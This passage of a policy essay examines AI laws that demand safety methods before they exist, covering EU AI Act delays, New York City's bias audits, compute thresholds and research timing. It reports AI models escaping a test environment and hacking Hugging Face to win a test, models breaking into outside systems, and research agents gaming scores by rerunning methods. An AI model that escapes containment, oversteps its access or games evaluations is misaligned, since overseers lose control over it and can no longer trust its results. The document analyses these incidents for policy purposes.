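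Legislators can go further by making a duty depend on the presence of a dangerous capability, which is easier to show than its absence. For example, a law could require strong filters on any model that gives useful help with a biological weapon in testing. But a developer with poor testers would find no dangerous capability and so escape the duty. A law could close this loophole by requiring the filters unless the developer shows convincingly that its model is harmless, much as Anthropic introduced safeguards when it could no longer rule out a danger. Some harmless models would then carry filters they didn't need, which matters little if filters are cheap. It would be much harder to justify making every developer that can't rule out a danger protect its weights against foreign governments.

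This reply is persuasive for misuse, where a filter or a limit on access reduces the danger whatever the model's objectives are. It is less persuasive for a model that might deceive its own developer, because both the safeguards and the Illinois duty to report deception depend on detecting it.

The table grades each method against the demand it would have to meet. The grades are judgements, and some of the demands are proposals or implications of a law rather than explicit duties.

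| Demand | Method | Step reached | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check hiring software for bias (New York City) | Ratio comparing outcomes for different groups | 4: auditors use it | No new method needed |
| Evaluate a model for dangerous capabilities (EU, Article 55) | Capability evaluations | 2, with some written protocols | A common protocol, and tests that stay hard enough |
| Show that a model lacks a dangerous capability | Many failed attempts by skilled testers | 2, for limited claims | Agreement on how hard testers must try |
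| Check that a developer follows its own framework (Illinois, from 2028) | Independent audit of records and controls | 3, borrowed from other industries | A standard for frontier AI, and enough independent auditors |
| Notice and report a model's deception (Illinois) | Monitoring and linear probes | 1 | Fewer false alarms, and repetition by outsiders |
| Justify continuing a training run (OpenAI's proposal) | Safety case | 1, with some templates | An agreed standard of proof, and outside review |
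| Show that a model has no hidden objective (implied, on Seth and Sankarapu's reading of SB 53) | Interpretability | 1 | A method that works on the largest models, and access for outsiders |

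## What happens when a legal demand arrives before the methods

When a law imposes a duty that nobody yet knows how to perform, several things can happen. Legislators may postpone the duty. Companies may comply on paper without achieving the law's purpose. Officials may regulate something easier to measure, and keep doing so after it no longer tracks the danger. Companies may give up the activity. Or someone may develop the methods under pressure from the law, as happened with the catalytic converter after the Clean Air Act.

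### How the EU came to postpone its high-risk duties

The AI Act's high-risk duties cover AI in areas such as hiring, credit, education and policing, and in products such as medical devices and lifts. One of these duties requires the company that puts a system on the market to make sure it reaches "appropriate levels" of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. The Act doesn't say what level is appropriate. Paul and Nandy (2026) point out in *Governance-as-Code* that anyone who wants to turn that phrase into a pass-or-fail test has to pick a number.

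Harmonised standards were meant to guide that choice. The Commission requested them from two European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, in May 2023, which its Joint Research Centre describes as well in advance of the Act's adoption. The first deadline was April 2025, according to a timeline from the Council of the European Union. In September 2024 the two bodies reported "significant delays", and the Commission renewed its request the next year, citing the subject's technical complexity and novelty. The new deadline was August 2026, the month most of the duties were due to start, so companies would have had no time to apply the standards even if they had arrived on time.

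In a newsletter on the delay, adamleonsmith gives several causes. The standards were complex, the timetable was tight and the standards bodies had limited resources. They also had to build consensus in one of the largest and most diverse European standards committees in memory. Finally, the Act contained requirements that existing international standards work did not cover. Only this last cause, and perhaps part of the first, is a lack of methods. The rest come from a shortage of people and time, as one would expect on the institutions-first view.

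In October 2025, CEN and CENELEC announced that a small group of experts would finish six of the most delayed drafts, aiming to make the standards available by the end of 2026 (*Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards*, 2025). The two bodies also cut the number of stages before publication. According to the law firm CMS, several committee members warned that this could undermine consensus and have serious unintended consequences.

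A month later the Commission proposed postponing the duties in a package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president, said this was "not about backing down from the rules", and that standards and guidelines had to be in place first (TRT World, *EU delays rollout of high-risk AI regulations until end of 2027*). The proposal also cited delays in appointing national authorities and the bodies that would assess products, and the risk of much higher compliance costs.

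The Commission also missed a deadline of 2 February 2026 for guidelines on which systems count as high-risk, and an official said it needed more time to provide legal certainty, according to National Law Review's *What to Know About the European Commission’s Draft Guidelines*. It published a draft for consultation on 19 May.

The Omnibus became law as the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) and entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the main duties would have begun. It postponed the duties by sixteen months, to 2 December 2027, for systems in sensitive areas such as hiring, and by a year, to 2 August 2028, for AI in regulated products. The Commission had wanted the start date to depend on when standards or other support became available. Parliament and the member states chose fixed dates, so the duties will apply even if the standards are late again, unless legislators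 pass another delay.

The sixteen-month delay also means that more products will reach the market before the new dates, and these may never have to comply. A private company's hiring tool that reaches the market in November 2027 is exempt until its developer significantly changes the design, and the developer can keep selling identical copies. Systems for public authorities face stricter treatment.

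### Whether the late standards were a pretext

Critics think the Commission used the standards as an excuse to give industry what it wanted. In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus and Mistral, asked for a two-year pause. A Commission spokesman ruled this out, but four months later the Commission proposed a pause. It had known about the "significant delays" since the previous September, so the standards alone can't explain why it changed its mind. TRT World cites media reports that technology firms had lobbied to ease the rules and that Washington had raised concerns. In November 2025 more than a hundred civil society groups condemned the Omnibus package as a retreat on digital rights.

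The critics can also point to Article 41 of the Act, which lets the Commission write its own "common specifications" when the standards bodies miss their deadline. The Commission could have used that power instead of moving the dates, though it would have needed mostly the same scarce experts.

The standards bodies reported their delays well before the lobbying campaign of 2025, so nobody invented the problem to suit the companies. The Omnibus left the duties for general-purpose models in force and added a new ban on AI systems that make sexual images of people without their consent. If the Commission had only wanted to please industry, it would probably have gone further. Most likely, the missing standards were a real difficulty, and lobbying influenced how the Commission dealt with it.

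Companies could also have complied in some form without standards. Paul and Nandy wrote 43 automatic checks for the high-risk duties, and they require a company to record and justify every threshold it chooses. On two business systems, the checks found everything a manual expert audit found, with about 75% less labour. Two systems are a small sample, and a company that picks its own thresholds can pick easy ones, though a regulator can at least see and challenge them because they are recorded.

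The first harmonised standard arrived in October 2026. Arthur Cox's *Horizon Scanner* (2026) reports that companies following it will be presumed to meet Article 17, which requires a quality management system. El Filali and Bedar read Article 17 as implicitly requiring a company to evaluate its systems regularly and repeatably. Following the standard can ensure that a company runs tests, but it creates no presumption that its systems are robust or unbiased, because those duties are in other articles.

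Much work remains before December 2027. The Commission reviews each finished standard before the EU cites it, and it must still publish guidance on regulated products by 1 August 2027 and on monitoring systems after sale by 2 September 2027. After a complaint about transparency and the mix of experts in the standards committee, the EU's ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, asked the Commission on 27 November to address transparency (European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026)).

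### New York City's bias audits

New York City also postponed its law on hiring software, but only by about six months. Local Law 144, which the city council passed in 2021, applies to employers that use an "automated employment decision tool" to screen candidates or employees seeking promotion. An independent auditor must have checked the tool for bias within the past year. The employer must publish a summary of the results and tell candidates about the tool at least ten business days before using it. The fine is at most $500 for a first violation and at most $1,500 for later ones, and each day of use can count as a separate violation.

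The statute described the audit only as an impartial evaluation that tests for unequal effects by sex, race and ethnicity. The city later chose the impact ratio as the measure, which is a group's selection rate divided by the rate of the most selected group. If a tool selects 200 of 400 men and 90 of 300 women, the rates are 50% and 30%, so the women's ratio is 0.6. For tools that give scores, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median.

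The audit has no pass mark. An employer could publish the 0.6 and keep using the tool, although a rejected woman might then use the figure to sue under other discrimination laws. The audit also doesn't have to cover age or disability.

The employer also decides whether the law applies to it. The city's rules cover a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives the output more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including human ones. An employer that says a recruiter weighs the score equally with the candidate's CV doesn't have to commission an audit, and outsiders can't easily check what the recruiter does.

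In *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright, Muenster and colleagues had 155 students search for the required documents from 391 employers. They found audit reports from 18 employers, under 5%, and notices to candidates from 13. The researchers could not say how many of the rest were breaking the law, because an employer with no report might have no covered tool. They called this ambiguity "null compliance". Nearly all the published audits showed ratios above 0.8, a common rule-of-thumb threshold in American discrimination cases. The tools' results may have been that even across groups, but employers with worse results had the strongest reason to decide that the law did not cover them.

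*Auditing Work* (Groves, Metcalf and colleagues, 2024), based on interviews with experts and practitioners, found that the law did not clearly define which tools it covered or who counted as an independent auditor. Auditors, software vendors and employers had defined these themselves, in ways that failed to protect applicants.

The New York State Comptroller reviewed the city's enforcement in December 2025. The responsible department relied mostly on complaints and had received only two about hiring tools. It had checked 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The Comptroller's auditors looked at the same 32 and found at least 17 potential violations.

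Compliance became meaningless because employers decided for themselves whether the law covered them, and the city waited for complaints from applicants, who often had no way of knowing that software had rejected them. A better measure of bias would have changed little. Illinois's frontier AI law avoids part of this problem because a developer's revenue and computing records determine whether it must commission an audit.

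### The ban on cosmetics tested on animals

The EU first tried to ban the sale of cosmetics with animal-tested ingredients in 1993. The ban was due to start in 1998, but the law allowed a postponement if scientists had not made enough progress on alternatives. They had not, so the EU moved the date to 2000 and then to 2002. In 2003 legislators replaced this conditional ban with a staged one.

| Deadline | What became illegal |
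|---|---|
| 11 September 2004 | Testing finished cosmetics on animals in the EU |
| 11 March 2009 | Testing cosmetic ingredients on animals in the EU; selling cosmetics after new animal tests for most health effects |
| 11 March 2013 | Selling cosmetics after new animal tests for the three remaining kinds of effect |

The three remaining kinds, which were the hardest to study without animals, were harm from repeated use, harm to fertility or unborn children, and toxicokinetics, which is how a body absorbs, breaks down and gets rid of a substance. A dish of skin cells can show whether a cream irritates skin, but not how the liver would break the cream down or whether it would harm a foetus.

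The law required the Commission to review progress and to propose new legislation if the methods would not be ready by 2013. The Commission consulted panels of experts, who published their findings in 2011 (Adler and colleagues, *Alternative (non-animal) methods for cosmetics testing*). The experts expected replacements for skin allergy tests to take at least another seven to nine years. They expected some of the missing models for toxicokinetics to take five to seven years, and a full replacement to take longer. They could not estimate a date for replacing tests on repeated use, cancer and reproduction.

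The Commission considered delaying the ban or exempting ingredients with special benefits, but in March 2013 it let the ban take effect in full. It argued that changing the ban would go against the political choice Parliament and the member states had made, and would weaken the incentive to develop alternatives.

Cosmetics stayed in shops because companies could keep using ingredients they had tested on animals before the deadlines, so the main burden fell on new ingredients. Some animal testing also continued. A separate EU law on chemicals can still require animal tests, for instance to protect factory workers, and in 2023 the EU's General Court upheld such a requirement for two sunscreen ingredients used only in cosmetics. By then more than 1.2 million people had signed a petition asking the EU to close gaps like this one.

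The alternative methods made uneven progress. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose test guidelines many governments accept, adopted the first non-animal tests for skin allergy in 2015. In 2021 it adopted a guideline for combining them to replace the animal test, a couple of years later than the experts' most optimistic dates. Animal tests for harm from repeated use and harm to reproduction still have no general replacement, so safety assessors have to piece together evidence from similar chemicals, cell tests and computer models.

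It is hard to tell how much of this progress came from the ban, because the EU also spent about €238 million on alternative methods between 2007 and 2011, and the industry put €25 million into one joint programme. The deadline gave companies a reason to fund the research, but scientists had been working on alternatives since before the 1993 law.

Alternatives to animal testing for cosmetics were further from ready in 2013 than the AI standards were in 2026, yet the EU kept the cosmetics ban and postponed the AI duties. This is partly because a company can obey a ban on animal tests by not doing them, which spares the animals whether or not a replacement exists. The ban was also tolerable because existing products stayed on sale. A duty to show that an AI system is robust, however, achieves little until there are methods for showing it. The proposed ban on superintelligence is more like the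 cosmetics ban, since a company could obey it by not building superintelligence.

### Training compute as a stand-in for danger

When legislators can't measure what worries them, they often regulate something related that they can measure. *The Governance Misspecification Problem*, an article from the Institute for Law & AI, calls the substitute a proxy. A speed limit is a proxy for safe driving. It catches some safe drivers and misses some dangerous ones, but it is much easier to enforce than an order to drive safely.

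AI laws use training compute, the number of operations a computer performs while training a model. Its advantages are that a developer can estimate it before training starts, an inspector can check it against records, and models trained with more compute have tended to be more capable.

The 10²⁶ threshold in the American state laws was originally a temporary measure. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI used it only for reporting duties, and only until the Department of Commerce wrote its own definition. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but the laws of California, New York and Illinois still use the number.

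The proxy becomes less accurate as developers learn to train models more efficiently. Suppose a model needs 10²⁶ operations today to give serious help with a biological weapon, and the compute needed for a given level of ability halves every year. In four years, an equally able model would need only 6.25 × 10²⁴ operations, which is below even the EU's threshold of 10²⁵. If the price of computing also halved every two years, a run of 10²⁶ operations would then cost a quarter as much, so more developers would cross the threshold, including some whose models were no longer unusual. In one real example from the Institute, the price of training a basic image classifier to 93% accuracy dropped from $1,000 in 2017 to $5 in 2021.

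The threshold would still cover the largest models, which may be enough if the aim is to monitor the leading developers. It works badly for a danger that begins at a fixed level of ability, because smaller and cheaper models eventually reach that level.

American export controls on supercomputers went wrong in a similar way. In 1991 the government restricted the export of computers that could perform more than 195 million operations a second. Ordinary computers kept catching up, and by 2000 officials had raised the limit to 85,000 million, more than 400 times the original. But by then engineers could link cheap computers into clusters that outperformed most supercomputers, so the speed of a single machine no longer showed how much computing power a buyer could get. The limit hardly restricted anyone who wanted that power, yet it stayed in force until 2006.

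The supercomputer limit mostly needed raising, which exporters welcomed. A compute threshold for dangerous models may need lowering as training becomes more efficient, and each cut would bring in previously unregulated companies, which would probably resist. The EU has made lowering the threshold somewhat easier than the American states have, because the Commission can adjust it without a new law. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold after considering other evidence of its abilities.

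### The harm of demanding too early and of not demanding at all

The worst result of a premature demand is false assurance. A job applicant who reads a favourable bias audit may trust a tool that treats older people unfairly, because the law didn't require the auditor to check for age bias. An employer can correct that mistake by changing tools. But if officials let a company release a dangerous model's weights because it passed a weak test, nobody can take the copies back. False assurance therefore matters more for catastrophic risks than for most of the harms that earlier technology laws addressed.

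A rule that doesn't work as intended can also discredit regulation. In 2011 Nevada passed the first American law on driverless cars, but its definition was so broad that it covered ordinary new cars with automatic collision avoidance. The legislature had to repeal the law and write another. Postponements penalise companies that prepared early and make later deadlines less believable. The Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) warns companies not to count on a further extension, which suggests that some companies doubt the new dates.

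Large firms can gain from unclear rules because they can better afford to work out what the rules mean. If compliance costs €300,000 whatever a company's size, it takes 10% of revenue at a company earning €3 million and 0.03% at one earning €1 billion. The Omnibus is meant to limit this advantage by letting all small and medium-sized firms use a simplified quality management system, which only the very smallest could do before.

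The harms of having no legal demand are easier to miss because nobody has to report them. Between August 2026 and December 2027, European hiring tools might reject candidates unfairly without their developers having to check. Regulators also learn less when there is no law to study. Local Law 144 produced few audits, but researchers and the Comptroller were able to examine it, and later legislators can now avoid letting employers decide whether a law covers them.

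A legal demand that arrives before the methods to meet it is easiest to defend when even partial compliance reduces the harm and officials can correct the rule as they learn. It is most dangerous when people will rely on a certificate of compliance to do something irreversible. In that case, a legislature can still act early, but it would do better to restrict the activity than to certify it.

### Writing laws for methods that are not ready

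The most common answer is to phase in the requirements, and the two cosmetics laws show how much depends on what happens by default when the methods are late. The 1993 ban was postponed whenever they were late, so a company could reasonably expect another extension. Under the 2003 law, the ban would take effect unless legislators agreed to change it. The fixed dates in the EU's Omnibus follow the 2003 model. But fixed dates work better if the methods are due well before the requirement takes effect, so that companies have time to adopt them.

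The EU's Cyber Resilience Act, which covers the security of software and connected devices, requires companies to report attacks before they have to prove that their products meet its main security requirements. Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have had to give an early warning within 24 hours of learning that attackers are exploiting a weakness in their products, and a fuller notice within 72 hours. The main security requirements start only in December 2027, according to Mondaq's *Two-Minute Recap IT Law Matters Around The Globe* (2026). The first supporting standard came out on 18 November 2026, more than a year before those requirements start. In the meantime, regulators can learn from the reports which weaknesses matter most, though reporting helps only with dangers that developers can detect. Illinois has a similar sequence, with incident reports from 2027 and audits from 2028.

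A law can also require reasonable precautions without prescribing a method. The Omnibus bans AI systems that foreseeably and reproducibly produce sexual images of real people without consent, unless the provider has reasonable and adequate safeguards. These can include filters, refusal training and other options. Whether they are adequate depends partly on the state of the art, so the duty can become stricter as methods improve. This approach suits a harm that people can recognise when they see it, unlike a hidden objective.

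Review clauses are meant to catch a proxy before it becomes useless. The Institute for Law & AI recommends regularly checking whether a rule still serves its purpose, and stating that purpose in the law to guide the courts. It concedes that many agencies treat existing reviews as a formality. A review also helps only if someone can act on it quickly. In October 2022 the US Commerce Department restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China, and the chipmaker Nvidia began selling modified chips that stayed within the limits. A year later the department banned those too, and waived the usual waiting period so that the new rule took effect in less than a week. Most regulators can't move that fast, and companies have good reasons to want notice of a change.

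None of these designs produces a method by itself. A government that sets a deadline for a method can also fund the work, as the EU did with alternatives to animal testing. When the EU first asked for the AI standards in 2023, it could have funded more experts to draft them. Money would not have guaranteed success in either case, and toxicologists still can't fully replace some animal tests after decades of research. But money could have reduced many of the causes of the AI delay, such as too few people and too little time.

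## How early the work has to start

Preparing a safety method takes research time, to make it work, and adoption time, to replicate the results independently, write a protocol, gain acceptance and train staff.

Adoption can take as long as research. The EU waited nearly three and a half years for its first AI standard, even though companies have known its subject, quality management, for decades. Faster research does not necessarily speed up adoption. If a laboratory invented a detector for hidden objectives in one year rather than three, a committee would still have to agree on how many it must catch, and auditors would still have to practise using it. Many new results at once could even slow the committee by giving it more candidates to compare.

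### Reasons to wait and reasons not to

In *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014), the philosopher Toby Ord asked when people should do different kinds of work on distant dangers. His argument for waiting is that people see the distant future less clearly than the near future. Someone who spends ten years making self-improving AI safer may then learn that another danger was worse, that policy work mattered more, or that mainstream researchers would have solved the problem anyway. Ord thought it quite plausible that specific research done in 2014 had less than a tenth of the expected value of the same research done later.

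He thought other work was more valuable the earlier it was done. If a field is heading in the wrong direction, an early correction saves more effort than a late one. Training is useful for longer if it comes at the start of a career. An hour of recruiting can also produce many hours of work later, perhaps a hundred.

Ord's last reason for starting early is serial depth, meaning that some projects have stages that people must complete one after another. However many builders work on a skyscraper, they have to finish each storey before starting the next. He was less certain of this reason than of anything else in the essay, because the examples he knew from business suggested starting only a couple of years ahead. But he was writing about research, and getting research adopted adds more stages, largely in a fixed order, so serial depth probably matters more here than he suggested.

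Ord also made exceptions for early technical research that shows whether a danger is credible, or that gives a field enough academic standing to attract other researchers. The second exception resembles Critch's idea of legitimising a demand, but concerns scientists rather than legislators and companies.

Ord's case for waiting depended on when he made it. In 2014 he cited a survey in which the median expert gave a 50% chance of roughly human-level AI by 2040, and concluded that most of the risk was 25 to 35 years away. Twelve of those years have passed. He expected the best career advice to change over the decades from movement building towards specialist technical work, so someone who accepted his essay then could favour technical work now without contradicting it.

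### How much a three-year delay costs

This example uses invented numbers to show how research time and adoption time combine. A method needs three years of research and three of adoption. Demand for it arrives in year 2, 4, 8 or 12, with the probabilities in the table. The gap is the number of years from the demand until the method is finished, or zero if the method is ready first.

| Plan | Method ready | Gap if demand comes in year 2 (20%) | Year 4 (30%) | Year 8 (30%) | Year 12 (20%) | Expected gap |
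|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start now | Year 6 | 4 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 1.4 years |
| Start in three years | Year 9 | 7 | 5 | 1 | 0 | 3.2 years |
| Start in three years, after AI has halved research time | Year 7.5 | 5.5 | 3.5 | 0 | 0 | 2.15 years |
| Start in three years, after AI has cut research time to nothing | Year 6 | 4 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 1.4 years |

The expected gap is each gap multiplied by its probability, added up:

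- Start now: 0.2 × 4 + 0.3 × 2 = 1.4
- Start in three years: 0.2 × 7 + 0.3 × 5 + 0.3 × 1 = 3.2
- Start in three years with research time halved: 0.2 × 5.5 + 0.3 × 3.5 = 2.15

Waiting therefore adds 1.8 years to the expected gap, or 0.75 years if AI halves the research time. As long as adoption takes three years, waiting lengthens the expected gap unless the research takes no time.

These figures assume that the demand comes and that the method meets it. Suppose there is a 30% chance that the demand never comes, and a 50% chance that, if it does, it requires something else. The method then has a 35% chance of being useful (0.7 × 0.5). The expected benefit of starting now falls from 1.8 years to 0.63, or from 0.75 years to 0.26, which is about three months. To gain those three months, the researcher has to accept a 65% chance that the work is wasted. Someone who waited would know more about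 the coming law and might choose a better project, which is Ord's point about nearsightedness.

The result also depends on whether a late method is still useful. If a law requires fairer hiring software, a method that arrives two years late still helps everyone who applies for a job after that. If the danger is irreversible, a late method may be worthless, and what matters is the chance of being ready in time. In the example, that chance is 50% for someone who starts now and 20% for someone who waits three years. But waiting does not lower the chance if AI then halves the research time, since year 7.5 still comes before year 8.

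AI might shorten adoption too. If it halved both research time and adoption time from year 3 onward, someone who waited would be ready in year 6, with an expected gap of 1.4 years. Someone who started now would also benefit from faster adoption. Their method would start being adopted in year 3 and be ready in year 4.5, with an expected gap of 0.2 × 2.5 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.65 years.

Another way to save time is to start adoption before the research is finished. If auditors and a standards committee began a year early, the method would be ready in year 5 and the expected gap would fall from 1.4 years to 0.9. But the committee might write a standard around a method that turned out not to work, so starting early suits general preparation, such as training evaluators, better than settling the details of a test.

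The example leaves out the benefit that matters most to Critch. The date of the demand is fixed in the example, but he expects published methods to make demands easier to turn into law. If a finished method brought a useful law forward from year 8 to year 6, the gap would be zero either way, but people would have two more years of protection.

### What automated researchers can already do

The case for waiting is strongest if AI will soon do the research. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (April 2026) raised the question of whether models that already help to build their successors could give alignment researchers the same help.

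In August, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, by Chen, Wen and Kirchner, reported a larger test, done through a fellowship programme at Anthropic. AI agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 tried to correct ten known faults in small open models, including deception, flattery and obeying disguised harmful requests. For each fault, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read a survey of earlier research and the other agents' results, proposed a training method, and trained the model for about 30 minutes on a single chip. A separate program then scored the trained model on three to five benchmarks, and the agent tried again.

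A method's score was the geometric mean of the shares of possible improvement it achieved on each benchmark. For two benchmarks, this is the square root of the product, so a method that achieved 80% on one and nothing on the other would score zero. An agent therefore couldn't win by solving only one test. The agents never saw the test questions, and the researchers kept one benchmark for each fault secret from them.

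For all ten faults, the top method improved on the original model's score on the secret benchmark. The selected methods also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger, and they reduced faults in almost all simulated conversations where another AI tried to provoke those faults.

The researchers also paid 28 people with experience in AI safety to spend up to eight hours each devising methods for seven of the faults. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. For deception, Anthropic reports that the agents achieved 85% of the possible improvement, while the people achieved 20%. An agent cost about $4 an hour to run, compared with $150 an hour for a person. Agents that started from a human idea did no better than agents that chose their own.

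The comparison favours the agents, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge. The people couldn't test and revise their ideas, while the agents' figure is the best of roughly 150 attempts. The check for damage to a model's other abilities was also loose. Scores for following instructions fell for all ten faults, by 9.5 to 12 points for five of them, but they still passed because the check could only catch larger drops.

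A monitor flagged 39 of the 1,601 methods as cheating. In most cases, an agent had rerun the same method, hoping to get a better score by luck. None of the 39 became a reported result. But these agents were not trying hard to avoid detection, and a more determined one might tamper with the scoring.

In a further trial, Claude Sonnet 5 worked on an early version of the slightly more capable Claude Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours, it had raised that version's alignment score to 65%, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released. This suggests that a weaker model can do some of the alignment work on a stronger one, which matters for the timing argument.

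### What to leave to future systems

If these results hold up, halving the research time may be a cautious assumption for faults that people can already measure. Leaving such work to later systems would do little harm, and those systems could work on the models that exist by then. A researcher might spend three years on a training method against flattery and then find that agents could have produced a better one in a weekend.

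An automated researcher needs a score to improve, and few of the methods that regulators lack have a reliable one. For example, nobody can reliably score whether a model is free of hidden objectives. Chen and colleagues warn that agents have nothing to work towards when a fault is new or rare, and that some faults may appear only after days of work, which makes each experiment slow. They also cite an argument by Bowkis and colleagues that automated research is dangerous when people can't judge the results well, because they will miss errors. Automation may therefore speed up work on the methods that are closest to use and help much less with the ones furthest from it.

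It also makes some human work more urgent. Chen and colleagues suggest that people choose or build the benchmarks, AI agents search for promising methods, and people then refine those methods. If the agents arrive in three years and nobody has built a valid test for deception by then, they will have no useful score to improve. In the invented example, work on the tests should therefore start now, even if work on the training methods can wait.

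AI may help less with adoption. Agents could rerun each other's experiments and draft protocols in hours, but a regulator would be unlikely to accept a replication as independent if the same company's model had also done the original work. Members of a standards committee would still need time to read the drafts and argue about them.

On Critch's account of legitimacy, computational social choice is a particularly poor candidate for delegation to future AI systems. A future system might devise an excellent rule for combining the wishes of millions of people, but it couldn't produce the necessary common knowledge by calculating. Delegation would also be circular, because someone would have to decide whose instructions the system followed while it worked out the rule, and that is itself a question of social choice. Future systems could still draft rules and predict their effects, if people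 had time to argue over the rules before they took effect.

### When the demand arrives overnight

The example spreads the demand over twelve years, but political attention often comes in bursts. The standard account is the political scientist John Kingdon's *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), which distinguishes three largely independent streams: the problems people notice, the proposals specialists work on, and political events such as elections. A policy window opens when a crisis or a change of government lets advocates join the three. It usually closes soon, as attention moves on or officials feel they have dealt with the matter. Specialists often develop proposals years before anyone in power wants them, and those that look technically feasible are more likely to survive. Work that starts only when the window opens will probably come too late.

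An opportunity for AI regulation arose in July 2026. While OpenAI was testing the hacking abilities of two of its models, they escaped from the test environment, got onto the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, to gain an advantage in the test. According to Financial Express' *AI kill switch coming soon*, Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July and said an AI agent was probably responsible. OpenAI confirmed on 21 July that its models had carried out the attack, and members of the House of Representatives introduced two bills on 23 July.

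They could act so quickly because the drafts already existed. The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) has a drafting date of 13 July, before the public knew about the attack. The FRONTIER Act came out of the Great American AI Act, a 269-page discussion draft. According to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026), that draft already included transparency and audit provisions when its sponsors released it on 4 June. Fathom had also developed its independent verification model in advance. Before OpenAI's disclosure, Senator Mark Warner had proposed testing by the National Security Agency, according to Henrys's *White House monitors OpenAI's 'rogue' AI incident as lawmakers propose 'kill switch'*.

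| Proposal | When it was ready | Technical tool it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Compulsory incident reports (AI Incident Reporting Act) | June | None, for incidents that people notice |
| Independent audits (FRONTIER Act) | Draft on 4 June, bill on 23 July | Tests that show whether safeguards against catastrophe are adequate; only partly available |
| Government testing before release (Warner) | By 21 July | Capability evaluations; available, though without a common protocol |
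| Power to order a shutdown (AI Kill Switch Act) | Draft by 13 July, bill on 23 July | A switch, which exists for models on the company's own computers, and a way to notice a model that hides what it is doing, which mostly doesn't |
| Containment rules in the FRONTIER Act | Sought in August | An agreed standard for how strong containment must be; not yet available |
| Tracking of AI research done by AI (Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act) | August | A reliable measure of how much of the work people no longer check; not yet available |

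The last two proposals came after the incident. Kelley (2026), in *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act*, reports that Representative Suhas Subramanyam wanted containment added because of the incident at Hugging Face. The sponsors of the monitoring bill said that the government has no reliable way to track how fast AI companies are handing research over to their models. MeriTalk's *Bipartisan House Bill Would Task NIST With Tracking Self-Improving AI* reports that one sponsor, George Whitesides, presented the bill as a response to the *Pacing the Frontier* letter. The bill would direct a centre at NIST to do the tracking and let its evaluators ask companies for internal figures, but companies could decline. In this case, the political demand came first, and the bill is meant to start work on the tracking tool.

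A draft prepared in advance may not fit the crisis that makes people want it. The AI Kill Switch Act lets officials order a shutdown only after a "covered incident", which must occur outside "red-teaming or other structured testing". The July attack began in a structured test, so OpenAI could argue that the law would not have applied. Officials could reply that the bill defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment, which the models had left.

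The switch would also have been of limited use in July, because someone first has to know which model to turn off. The bill also leaves little time for adoption, since officials would have 90 days to write rules requiring a shutdown capability but 180 days to publish voluntary standards for how to shut a model down.

Auditors would face a harder problem, because the available tests can miss severe misalignment. Anthropic's models had also broken into outside systems during tests, and the company wrote that its audits before release had not warned it of misalignment this severe. It has since added tests for the behaviour, but says the most worrying behaviour is still difficult to find before release. If Congress had passed the FRONTIER Act in July, the first licensed verifiers would have started with tests that had recently missed a serious case.

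The June export controls on two Anthropic models show how a missing tool can make a government's response less precise. According to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026), the controls covered only foreign nationals, but Anthropic cut off everyone because it had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time. In *AI is already too powerful*, Lieu (2026) argues that "Emergencies are the wrong time to invent procedure" and cites these controls in support of his kill-switch bill.

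Having proposals ready did not produce a law, however. In August, Rep. Ted Lieu said Congress had to pass his bill that year (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *‘AI Kill Switch’ bill needs to be passed this year*, 2026). *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that none of the eleven bills cleared by the House Science Committee had reached the House floor by 17 September. The FRONTIER Act, which went to a different committee, was still waiting for a hearing. By late November, Congress had passed none of the proposals in the table.

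The election that month may have created another opportunity for regulation. Lau and colleagues report that more than two dozen House members have also formed a caucus to assess the causes of AI failures and advise Congress on how to respond, so proposals may follow the next incident even faster.

The July window is mixed evidence for the preparation view. The bills that appeared first had been ready beforehand, as Kingdon's account predicts. But their sponsors had mostly prepared legal powers and institutions, and did not wait for the tests those institutions would need. Fathom praised the FRONTIER Act for not fixing a single testing method in law. Under a bill like this, researchers can finish a method after the window has closed, as long as they finish it before the duty begins.

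### Thirty years, six years or less

In 2020, Critch was looking 10 to 30 years ahead, but Illinois made independent audits compulsory less than six years later. A researcher who planned for 2030, the earliest date in that range, and whose method needed six years of work could reasonably have started in 2024. The method would then be ready in 2030, two years after the first Illinois audits. If the researcher had started in November 2020, when Critch posted, the method would be ready in November 2026, a little over a year before those audits begin.

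Some researchers now plan for much shorter periods. The Technical Governance Team at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute sees a significant chance that someone will develop smarter-than-human AI before 2030, although its members disagree about the date. It concentrates on the shorter timelines because it expects them to be more dangerous and to leave less time for safety work. It therefore studies questions such as how to verify restrictions on AI research and when governments should stop a dangerous project, and leaves alignment research to others. In one paper, it examines how governments could become unable to slow AI development even if they wanted to. If that can happen, methods meant to support regulation will be useful only if they are ready while governments can still enforce their demands.

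Short timelines weaken the case for slow, basic research. In the invented example, a project that needed eight years of research and three of adoption would be ready in year 11, so it would help only if the demand came in year 12, which has a 20% chance. A researcher who expects the decisive period to come before 2030 would do better to write a protocol for a method that already works, or train people to use that method.

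Ord argues in *Broad Timelines* that the evidence is too thin to pin down when AI will have transformative effects, and that people should plan as a group for a wide range of dates. Although each researcher has to pick a project, a field of several hundred can put most of its effort into methods for the next few years and still keep some people on questions that may take a decade.

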